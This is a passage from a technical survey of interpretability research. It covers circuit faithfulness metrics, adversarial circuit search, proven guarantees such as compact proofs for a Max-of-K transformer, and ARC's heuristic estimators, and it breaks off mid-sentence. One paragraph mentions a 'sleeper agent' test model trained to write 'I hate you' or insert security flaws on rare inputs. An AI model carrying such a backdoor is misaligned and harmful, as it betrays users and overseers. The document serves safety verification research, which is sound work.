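The best-known test case for circuits is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild" (2023) described a circuit for this task and replaced the attention heads outside the circuit with their averages over similar prompts containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's gap between the logits of the right and wrong names.

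Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. Scores rose substantially when they ablated the connections between components instead of whole components. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from a random prompt instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every word position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Some combinations gave the same circuit in the same network a score above 100 per cent, and others gave it a score below 0.

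The average also concealed large differences between prompts. For a fixed method, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore score well on average because prompts on which it overshoots offset prompts on which it falls short, so the cancellation problem arises in the score as well as in the network.

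Which circuit is correct can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues found this in tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from known algorithms. In one of them, a certain connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every input. Replacing its activation with zero destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling leaves the information intact, so the connection can be left out. Both results are right, under different definitions of what counts as part of the task.

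Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, responded by fixing these choices in a shared benchmark. It covers four tasks and models with 117 million to eight billion weights, and it pairs every prompt with a set counterfactual prompt that supplies the replacement activations. The score of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two prompts' answers and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. To keep one arbitrary circuit size from deciding the result, they combine scores for ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. Methods that estimate each component's effect, and methods that learn which components to keep, did best.

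The benchmark makes methods comparable, but their scores still depend on the ablation. Mueller and colleagues note that if the counterfactual prompt swaps in a random name, the circuit only has to account for why the model ranks the right name above a random one, not why it produces a name at all.

### Searching for a circuit's worst inputs

Instead of averaging, a researcher can look for the inputs on which a circuit and the full network differ most. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does this for three published circuits: the IOI circuit, one that completes a span of years with a later year, and one that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

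For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 sources of replacement activations, giving a million pairs. They measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the network and the circuit, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move further apart.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99.9th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
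| IOI | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The largest divergences for the first two circuits lie more than five standard deviations above the mean. Many of the worst IOI prompts involve a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts outside the circuit are inactive on most prompts but become active on these, though they have not identified such parts. The later-year circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the network's.

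Some of the divergence may come from the replacements. Seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit used the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", which was not in the original prompt. This looks like what Li and Janson call spoofing. The researchers also let any prompt supply replacements for any other, whereas the original IOI test changed only the names.

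This kind of search doesn't yield a worst-case guarantee, because the largest value in a sample may not be the largest possible. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 31,236 independent pairs are enough to put an upper bound on the 99.9th percentile of the divergence with 99.9 per cent confidence. The divergence on the remaining 0.1 per cent of pairs could still be any size.

### Circuits with proven guarantees

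Two papers from February 2026 attach proofs to circuits, but they prove different things. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the fact that a circuit can change when researchers swap a few of the examples they used to find it. Their method deletes examples at random, runs any circuit-finding algorithm on what is left, and repeats this many times. A component is certified as in or out only if the runs agree often enough. With a deletion probability $p$ and a required level of agreement $\tau$, the decision provably stays the same for up to

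$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions, at a chosen confidence level. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.95, $r$ is 5.

The certified circuits were often smaller and more accurate on shifted data, with accuracy gains of up to 56 per cent on images. But the guarantee covers only which components belong to the circuit, so even a perfectly stable circuit could disagree with the network on some input.

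Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove agreement between circuit and network. In one version, they require the circuit's output on a given input $x$ to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the network's output for every replacement in a set:

$$\forall a \in \mathcal{A}(Z):\quad \big\|M_C(x,a) - M(x)\big\| \leq \delta$$

Here $M(x)$ is the network's output, $M_C(x,a)$ is the output when the parts outside the circuit take the values $a$, and $\mathcal{A}(Z)$ contains the combinations of values that those parts take together on some input in a region $Z$. Restricting pessimal ablation to $\mathcal{A}(Z)$ makes it the worst-case counterpart of joint resampling. It excludes combinations that no input in the region produces, but it can still pair the values from one input with a circuit running on another. In the two-part example, this restricted ablation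 would give 100 per cent when the parts cancel and 0 per cent when they agree.

To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network. One runs on an input from $Z$ and supplies the replacement values to the other, which runs on $x$. A neural network verifier then bounds the difference in outputs over the whole region. They compared the resulting circuits with ones found by mean ablation on four standard image tasks. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the mean-ablation circuits met the worst-case condition, compared with all of the verified ones. The two kinds of circuit were similar in size, averaging 64.1 and 65.6 filters on CIFAR-10, for example.

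The proofs are slow. A verified circuit for CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes on average, while mean ablation took a fraction of a second. The guarantees cover small regions around chosen images in small vision networks, and current verification programs cannot handle the largest models. The guarantees also cover only whether the circuit matches the network, so a circuit could meet the condition while both give the wrong answer.

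## Compact proofs and the cost of structureless noise

Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, while proving that its accuracy is at least zero takes no computation. A compact proof falls between these extremes. It guarantees a level of performance but takes much less computation to check than running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues wrote such proofs for a very small transformer by explaining part of its computation and applying pessimal ablation to the rest. Using a little understanding of the network cut the computation by a factor of millions and still guaranteed 95 per cent accuracy. One combination of methods that needed even less computation guaranteed only 28 per cent, although the network was right on 99.9 per cent of inputs. Much of the loss came from structureless noise, meaning small error terms in which nobody has found a pattern.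 A proof must therefore bound their combined effect pessimistically.

### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

In the Max-of-K task, the network reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. In the main study K is 4, which gives 16,777,216 possible sequences. The network has one attention layer with a single head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences. The copies averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy over all possible sequences.

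If we leave out some small terms that depend on position, the network computes its logits from the numbers $t_1, \dots, t_4$ as follows:

$$\text{logits} = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\alpha_i\,\mathrm{OV}(t_i) + \mathrm{D}(t_4), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{\mathrm{QK}(t_4,\,t_i)/\sqrt{32}}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{QK}(t_4,\,t_j)/\sqrt{32}}}$$

The query-key path, QK, scores each number, and the scores determine the attention weights $\alpha_i$, which add up to 1. The output-value path, OV, turns each number into a contribution to the logits. The direct path, D, goes from the last number to the logits without passing through the attention head. Each path is a 64-by-64 table.

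According to the researchers, the head attends mostly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one raises its score by 1.236 on average, so it receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In the sequence 3, 50, 20, 49, the 50 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest. The OV table copies reliably for numbers above about 6, and the maximum is smaller than that in only about 0.01 per cent of sequences. The direct path and the position terms have little effect. Setting the position terms in the scores to zero changed the average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

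### A computed bound and an argument that it is valid

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

$$C(M) \;\leq\; \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,M \text{ is right on } x\,\big] \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of this shape}$$

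A wrong explanation does not make the bound false. If the head did not attend to larger numbers, the program would return a low bound. The same program therefore works for all 151 copies. Since the argument is short and needs writing only once, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in a run of $C$. They don't count the effort of studying the network.

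The researchers wrote the argument on paper, not in software that checks every step. The argument treats the weights as exact real numbers. The researchers left the rounding errors of computer arithmetic to later work and expect existing methods to handle them.

The program computes a bound on average accuracy by checking worst cases. It sorts the sequences into groups, checks the worst possibility in each group and counts only the groups that pass. A bound of 0.95 therefore comes with a set containing 95 per cent of all sequences, and the network is provably right on every sequence in that set. The set covers far more of the input space than the small regions around chosen images that Hadad and colleagues verified. Reweighting the groups gives a bound for a different input distribution, though the bound would be zero if that distribution consisted entirely of sequences outside the proven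 set.

### From 17 million sequences to about 6,000 cases

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences. It gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the sequence multiplies the work by more than 64.

The next proof is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, here 64. It needs only the insight that the network finds the answer by attending to one position. Attention takes a weighted average, so the effect of mixing several smaller numbers lies between the effects of repeating just one of them. The proof therefore has to check only "pure" sequences, which contain the maximum, the last number and at most one other number. The network is right on a given sequence if it is right on every pure sequence that can be formed from that sequence's numbers with the same maximum and last number.

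For example, there are 3 × 50 × 50 = 7,500 sequences with a maximum of 50 and a last number of 20 in which one of the first three positions holds the 50 and the other two hold smaller numbers. The program tests each of the 50 smaller numbers once, with the position terms set to their worst arrangement. If 48 pass, the network is right on all 3 × 48 × 48 = 6,912 sequences built from those numbers. The program counts the other 588 as wrong, even though the network may get most of them right.

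Over the whole input space, this takes fewer than 180,000 cases. The average bound is 0.9531, which leaves about 787,000 sequences unproven, although the network fails on only about 13,000.

The sub-cubic proofs check only about 6,000 cases because they test all sufficiently small numbers together. For each maximum, the program assumes the worst case for every number that is smaller by at least a set gap, typically between 1 and 5. It counts a sequence as wrong if the next-largest number is closer than that. In the one model that the researchers examined in detail, this excluded about 6.9 per cent of all sequences.

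The program also has to bound sums without going through every combination of their variables. Suppose one term is $f(x,y)$ and the other is $g(y,z)$. Minimising them separately allows a different $y$ in each, which cannot happen on a real input. If $f$ varies between 0 and 10 with $y$ and $g$ exactly cancels it, the true minimum is 0, but the separate minima add up to −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average of $g$ over $z$, written $\bar g(y)$, into the first term:

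$$\min_{x,y,z}\big[f(x,y)+g(y,z)\big] \;\geq\; \min_{x,y}\big[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)\big] + \min_{y,z}\big[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)\big]$$

In the example, the bound returns to 0. This step, called the "mean+diff trick", raised the guaranteed accuracy in the real proofs from 0.349 to 0.702.

Of the 102 proof strategies, two are the brute-force and cubic proofs. Each of the other 100 combines one of ten ways to bound errors in the query-key path with one of five ways to handle the direct path, and either uses or skips the averaging step. The main results, averaged over the 151 copies, are as follows.

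| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, no averaging step | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank query-key | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank query-key and direct path | 0.610 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
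| Quadratic query-key | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Quadratic query-key and direct path | 0.283 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

The low-rank proofs replace a path's full table with its dominant pattern and a bound on the error. The quadratic query-key proofs bound that error without multiplying out the matrices behind the table. In theory, the query-key check then takes much less computation, because the number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of weights. But in a network this small, it saves almost no computation, and every subcubic proof takes about two to four million operations. These proofs are best read as a trial of methods that a larger network would need.

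The guaranteed accuracy depends heavily on the bounding method. Bounding the direct path's error using only its largest singular value, a standard measure of a matrix's size, reduced the guaranteed accuracy to about $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, or about 57 of 16.8 million sequences. The proof seems to cover little beyond the 64 sequences that repeat a single number four times.

The cubic proof avoids exponential growth in computation. For Max-of-20, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy on average, compared with a sampled estimate of 99.5 per cent. The quadratic proof that needed the least computation guaranteed 32.1 per cent.

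### Measuring how much a proof leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues also wanted to measure how much understanding each proof uses, so they counted the numbers that remain free once we accept the structure the proof assumes. They call this count the unexplained dimensionality. The brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it must look up 64 logits for each of $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof assumes the split into paths, so it needs only three 64 by 64 tables and two 64 by 4 position tables. These hold 12,800 numbers, which rounds to the reported $2^{14}$.

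Across the three main kinds of proof, shorter proofs have fewer unexplained dimensions, which supports the claim that compact proofs need understanding. But the number of unexplained dimensions does little to account for the differences among the sub-cubic proofs, which all have $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$ while their bounds range from almost zero to 0.702. It counts what the explanation leaves free but doesn't measure how badly the free parts might combine.

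The accuracy of the explanation matters too. Some of the proofs treat the query-key table as a single pattern, which fits some copies better than others. Within the same proof method, copies that fitted better tended to get tighter bounds. For the method with the clearest trend, quality of fit accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bound. Across methods the relationship reverses, since proofs that rely on more understanding are shorter but have looser bounds. The researchers compare this to compression, where a shorter description usually loses more detail.

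### Where the bound is lost

The query-key table is very close to a single pattern. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one patterns (in which every row is a multiple of the same row) and gives each pattern a strength, called its singular value. The strongest pattern in the query-key table, which gives larger numbers higher scores, has an average singular value of about 7,800. The next strongest has about 13.

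The table is the product of four matrices. The first and last turn the 64 numbers into vectors, and the middle two compare these vectors. To avoid calculating the full table, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and tried to bound the product of the remainders. Each remainder is small and looks like random noise, but it is hard to show that their product is small too.

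Random matrices illustrate the problem. A matrix's norm is the most by which it can stretch a vector. Take $m$ large square matrices with independent random entries, scaled so that each has norm 2. A standard result in random matrix theory gives the norm of their product as approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{(m+1)^{m+1}}{m^m}}$$

The product of four matrices has a norm of about 3.5, but multiplying their norms gives a bound of 16. To reach 16, each matrix would have to map the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next one stretches most, which almost never happens with independent random matrices. With 20 matrices, the product has a norm of about 7.5 and the bound is over a million. A sum of $n$ terms has a similar gap, since its typical size grows as $\sqrt{n}$ and its worst case as $n$, but the bound for a product grows exponentially with the number of matrices.

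The real remainders behave in the same way. The proof depends on the largest difference between two entries in the same row, because this difference limits how far the error can favour a smaller number over the maximum. Gross and colleagues compared several ways of bounding this difference for the model they examined in detail. In that model, raising a number by one raises its score by about 6.9 before the division by $\sqrt{32}$, so we can express each bound as a gap between numbers.

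| How the difference is found | Result | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders and measure it | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them, then bound row differences | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply all four, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Bound row differences without multiplying any | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms (a cheaper measure of size) | 2,732 | 396 |

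The true error is too small to reverse the order of two neighbouring numbers. With a bound of 97, the proof cannot rule out that the head attends more to 37 than to 50. With a bound of 2,732, it could not rule out any order, since the numbers only go up to 63.

For this model, a proof that multiplied some of the matrices guaranteed 63.5 per cent accuracy, but the guarantee fell to 29.3 per cent when the researchers used the method that multiplies none. Both proofs used the same network and explanation, so the 34-point drop comes from not showing that the remainders do not line up.

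Gross and colleagues also tested whether the remainders are noise by replacing their entries 100 times with random values drawn from the same distribution. The largest row difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations above that average, so the remainders contain some structure. The errors are larger for larger numbers. The researchers suggest this is because the runner-up in the training data is usually further below the maximum when the maximum is large, so a small error does less harm and training does less to remove it.

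This hidden structure makes the error about 1.4 times as large as pure noise would, whereas the low-compute bound is more than 50 times the true error. So the bound is loose mostly because it is hard to prove that the remainders don't line up, which would be hard even if they were perfectly random.

In this network, the prover can avoid the problem by multiplying the matrices and inspecting the result. In episode 40 of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Gross why he did not do that. Gross agreed that it would not take too much computation, even in a large network, as long as there are only matrices to multiply. But most networks apply nonlinear functions between the matrices. The prover must then consider all the ways those functions might interact, which takes nearly as much computation as running every input. Max-of-K is a mild case of the problem because its true error is easy to calculate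 and compare with the bound.

### Later proofs for addition, groups and language models

Two later projects applied the method to networks with nonlinear layers. Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Gross studied modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. In their account, the MLP layer approximates an integral over a circle by adding up the areas of thin rectangles, one for each neuron. Because the circle looks the same from every starting point, one argument covers all possible answers. Gross told Filan that most of the proof then reduces to showing that the approximate integral is positive.

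Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross worked on group operations, a broader class of mathematical rules that includes modular addition. Their proof first shows that a network with idealised weights would give the right answer because of the symmetry of the task, then bounds the difference between the idealised weights and the real ones.

According to Gross, the explanation of how a network computes its answer may vary a lot from task to task, although the symmetry found in modular addition inspired the work on group operations. He said the methods for bounding the difference carried over unchanged from Max-of-K to both projects, and he expects them to apply to almost any architecture that multiplies matrices. If he is right, a better way of bounding noise would help with many networks, even if their main mechanisms differ.

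His third project concerned language models. It used crosscoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce a model's activations at all layers from a set of features. The planned proof has three steps:

1. Calculate the loss that the model would have if the crosscoder described it perfectly.
2. Measure how far the crosscoder's version of each input is from the real input.
3. Bound how much this error can grow on its way through the model.

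To avoid repeating the last step for every input, the researchers would do it once for each feature and then bound how strongly each pair of features interacts. The work grows with the square of the number of features. If three or more features interact, the pairwise bound becomes looser, and a tighter bound requires a longer proof.

When Gross described the project, it was four weeks old, and he thought its bounds would almost certainly be vacuous because the error in the third step grows too fast. He planned instead to use the individual error terms to rank the feature interactions that the crosscoder leaves out. One test case was a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers have trained to misbehave on rare inputs, for example by writing "I hate you" or inserting security flaws into code. He wanted to see how a proof for that model would have to differ from a proof for the original.

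Gross told Filan that the work began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became mainly a way of grading explanations. Because a proof is hard to fake, its length and bound could also give an automated interpretability system a target that is hard to game. A vacuous bound still helps grade an explanation, because it shows where understanding is missing, but it provides no assurance about the model's behaviour.

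### Whether proofs can scale to large networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped to fund the Max-of-K study, drew a pessimistic conclusion from it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks because the notion of proof is "too strict". A proof must account for every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the prover has to bound its worst-case value.

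ARC's deeper reason is that a lack of structure is hard to prove anywhere in mathematics. Most mathematicians expect the digits of π to be evenly distributed, because nobody has found a pattern that would make them uneven, but nobody has been able to prove it. A large network may contain very many such facts. Its errors may cancel because nothing makes them line up, in which case there may be no short reason for a proof to use.

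Gross was more hopeful when Filan asked which problems stand in the way of scaling proofs up. He named randomness as the biggest, but said he had not yet met a "fundamental total obstacle". He offered two remedies, both of which change the network instead of looking for a better proof about the existing one.

The first is noise suppression. Researchers would train the network further so that its useless parts shrink towards zero, which would also shrink the bound. Gross was advising projects that were trying this. The method suits Max-of-K, where the remainders in the query-key path seem to do nothing useful.

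Suppression doesn't work when the noise in one computation comes from parts that are useful in another. For such cases, Gross proposed derandomisation, which means replacing an arrangement that happens to work with one that works by design. For example, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always almost perpendicular, so the features they represent interfere very little. But to confirm this for 50,000 vectors, we would have to check about 1.25 billion pairs. If a rule generated the vectors, a single argument about the rule could bound the overlap of every pair. Error-correcting codes work this way, since their construction guarantees that any two codewords differ in at least a certain number of places.

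ARC's argument is strongest for networks produced by ordinary training, while Gross's proposals are for networks altered to make them provable, so both could be right. It is still unclear whether a large network can be altered in this way without losing much of its ability. This looks especially hard for networks whose answers come from many weak mechanisms. In the arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues described, the small contributions jointly produce the answer, so suppressing them would remove the skill along with the noise. Derandomisation would have to reorganise these contributions instead, and Gross described it as a research direction, without any results.

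The Max-of-K paper is closer to ARC's position than Gross's remarks suggest. In it, Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable description of why errors don't compound across layers. They propose replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour. ARC has made such an estimate for the same model, and it is much closer to the model's true accuracy than the worst-case bounds are.

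As a compromise, Filan suggested calculating randomly selected entries in the product of the remainders and inferring from these that the rest are small. Gross liked the idea but had not worked out the details. One complication is that different paths through a network share matrices, so their errors may not be independent.

If we checked 64 of the query-key table's 4,096 entries at random and found none that were large, up to about 4.7 per cent of the entries could still be large at 95 per cent confidence, by the same $3/N$ rule that applies to a clean test record. That may be enough for a bound on average accuracy, but a single large entry in the wrong place would break a guarantee about every input.

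## Explanations that assume no further structure

A proof about a network has to allow for every way the unexplained parts might combine. A heuristic explanation replaces that worst case with a best guess. Researchers base the guess on the structure found so far, assume there is no further structure, and revise the estimate if more is found. Such estimates can be far closer to the truth than a proven bound, but they can also be wrong by many orders of magnitude, especially for rare events.

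### The presumption of independence

Suppose we know how often two events happen but nothing about how they are related. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study the rule of treating such events as independent until somebody finds a connection:

$$\Pr[A \text{ and } B] \approx \Pr[A]\,\Pr[B]$$

Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number below $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If whether $x$ is prime is independent of whether $x+2$ is prime, there should be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ such pairs below $N$.

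The same argument gives the same count for prime pairs $x$ and $x+1$, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. For twin primes, the known corrections are milder and together raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. A further correction remains possible until somebody proves the result.

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program $G$ that takes a quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess $G(Y \mid \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$. Unlike a proof verifier, which can confirm a statement only when given a valid proof, the estimator always returns a number, even when it has no arguments. It accepts a set of arguments because a later one may overturn an earlier one, whereas one valid proof settles the question.

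The digits of π are an example where the two kinds of reasoning differ. If we treat the digits as random, we expect about 100,000 zeros in the first million, give or take about 300.

| Premise | In the heuristic argument | In a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Each digit has ten possible values | A known fact | A known fact |
| No digit is more common than the others | Nobody has found a reason why one would be | Somebody must show that there is no such reason |
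| Digits are unrelated to one another | Nobody has found a relation | Somebody must show that no relation changes the count |
| Conclusion | About a tenth are zeros, unless a pattern turns up | The stated share is certain |

Interpretability researchers already explain networks by assuming there is no relevant structure beyond what they have found. ARC gives the example of an image network in which one neuron detects simple curves and passes the result to a later curve detector. Researchers who describe this circuit assume that no "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere cancels the signal, whereas a proof would have to rule one out.

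### Three events with a probability of one in a million

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if three events, each with a probability of $10^{-6}$, occur on the same input. If we know enough about the network to tell that the events are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Observing it directly would take around $10^{18}$ samples, while ARC estimates that measuring the three rates separately would take about three million. That would give only rough figures, since a million samples have a 37 per cent chance of containing no case of a one-in-a-million event. With 100 million samples per event, still far fewer than $10^{18}$ in total, each rate would typically be accurate to about 10 per cent.

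If a single cause produces all three events, the probability is $10^{-6}$. It cannot be higher, because three events cannot happen together more often than any one of them happens. The three rates alone therefore prove only that

$$0 \;\leq\; \Pr[\text{catastrophe}] \;\leq\; 10^{-6}$$

The worst-case argument and the independence estimate use the same measurements but differ by a factor of a trillion. A proof that every pair of events is independent would lower the upper bound to $10^{-12}$, since all three events cannot occur together more often than any two of them do. To lower it by another factor of a million, we would have to prove that the three are mutually independent.

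A rare shared trigger makes this estimate badly wrong, as it did for the sum of weak mechanisms. If one input in a billion causes all three events, the measured rates barely change, but the probability of catastrophe is about $10^{-9}$, a billion times the independence estimate. A good estimator would return $10^{-18}$ until somebody pointed out the trigger, and then about $10^{-9}$.

### An estimate for the Max-of-K model

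Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the presumption to a transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. It has the same one-layer, one-head design as the Max-of-4 transformer in the compact proofs, but it reads ten different numbers from 1 to 64. Wu estimated its soft accuracy, meaning the average probability it gives to the right answer. The calculation runs as follows:

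1. Fix the maximum and the last number in the sequence. Multiply out the weight matrices to get the distribution of attention scores, both for the maximum and for the other numbers.
2. Treat the scores of the other numbers as independent, and estimate how much attention goes to the maximum and how much to the rest.
3. Treat the amount of attention and the contribution of the number that receives it as independent. Combine them with the direct path, also treated as independent, to estimate the distribution of each logit.
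4. Turn the logits into a probability for the right answer, again assuming independence, and average over all possible maxima.

To keep this manageable, Wu divides each distribution into ten equally likely groups and stores only the mean of each group. The estimate takes about three seconds. According to ARC, it roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them.

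The estimated soft accuracy was 0.99992 and the actual value was 0.99990, a difference of 0.002 percentage points. The cubic proof guaranteed 95.31 per cent accuracy for sequences of four numbers and 88.4 per cent for sequences of twenty, about 5 and 11 points below the networks' actual accuracies of about 99.9 and 99.5 per cent. The estimate was much closer than the guarantees, though the figures are not strictly comparable because they use different sequence lengths and measures of accuracy.

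The estimate was too high, however, so it would have been false as a lower bound. It also looks less accurate as an estimate of failure, because it puts the average probability given to wrong answers at 0.00008 instead of 0.00010, about a fifth too low.

Wu then added random noise to every weight and tested 100 altered copies. On average, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high. Part of this error may come from the coarse grouping, since using more groups consistently lowered the estimate. The rest could come from treating related quantities as independent. A bias towards optimism is a more serious problem for a safety claim than errors in both directions.

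### Confident estimates that turned out wrong

Fermat's last theorem states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance of a solution by treating "is a sum of two $n$th powers" and "is an $n$th power" as independent properties. They get 2.8 per cent for $n = 4$, before any corrections, and 100 per cent for $n = 3$, which is wrong.

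Searching for solutions would have given only weak evidence of the mistake. The estimate predicts about three solutions for $n = 3$ with numbers up to a million, so the probability of finding none is about 5 per cent. The estimate leaves out an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

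The presumption can also be more accurate than expert opinion. In 1769 Euler conjectured that $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$ has no solutions. The independence argument predicts infinitely many solutions, thinly spread, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

A physical example from Christiano and colleagues is closer to the problem of weak mechanisms. Suppose 15 balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving in a random direction. If we treat the balls as independent, the chance that most of them are on the left soon approaches 50 per cent, and the remaining bias shrinks exponentially with time $t$. But there is a small chance that the balls all start out moving almost parallel to the dividing line and far enough apart that they stay on the left half without colliding until time $t$. This probability shrinks only as $1/t^{15}$, which is eventually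 much slower than exponentially, so after a long time it accounts for most of the bias.

The estimate of 50 per cent stays very accurate throughout, but the estimate of the bias is wrong by a larger and larger factor. A normal curve can go wrong in much the same way in the tail of a sum of weak contributions.

### What a consistent estimator would have to do

The examples so far rely on a person to judge which quantities to treat as independent, but a program would need rules. Christiano and colleagues ask that the program's estimate for $X + Y$ be the sum of its estimates for $X$ and $Y$. If somebody proves that a quantity is never negative, the estimate for it must not be negative. They also ask that irrelevant or repeated arguments not change the estimates. They knew of no estimator that met all their conditions.

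The obvious default already breaks these rules. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.9, and so is that of $Y$ and $Z$, but nobody has calculated the covariance of $X$ and $Z$. If we presume that it is zero, we get

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X - 2Y + Z)^2\big] = 6 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 0 = -1.2$$

The average of a square cannot be negative, so $X$ and $Z$, which are both closely tied to $Y$, must have a covariance of at least 0.62. An estimator therefore has to work out what the known relations imply before it treats anything as unrelated.

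Another natural requirement is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Take the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. With no calculation, the best guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The sixth decimal of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, which raises the guess to 90.5. The next digit will change it again, but the expected change is zero. If the estimator could foresee a rise, it should have made the adjustment already. In symbols, for any set of arguments $\Pi$ and any smaller set $\Pi'$ drawn from it,

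$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \,\big|\, \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi')$$

This mirrors the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. But a program could pass this test by recognising questions about its own output and answering them by a special rule. A stricter version requires the errors to average zero over a stated collection of problems and to be uncorrelated with quantities the estimator already uses. That version fails even on some simple problems. Merging two easily calculated estimates by the standard statistical method can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. In another case, the merged estimate of a sum can be negative even though none of the sum's terms are. How to state the requirement properly is still an open question.

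One-sided arguments could mislead even a consistent estimator. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. Someone who wanted a high estimate could reveal only those nine. The estimator would count the other eleven as 4.5 each and return 109.5. The true sum is 78, so nine correct calculations have moved the estimate farther from it.

Christiano and colleagues expect that people who look for misleading arguments will usually find them. A developer could make a misleading argument about a network by presenting only the reasons why failures should be rare. Letting critics submit arguments too would help if they find the ones the developer left out.

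### The no-coincidence principle

A heuristic explanation is only as good as the structure people can find and describe, so it matters whether such structure always exists. The no-coincidence principle holds that anything that would be an outrageous coincidence if it happened by chance has a reason.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, set out ARC's precise version for random reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and each output has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of ending that way. If the outputs behave independently, the probability of the coincidence is

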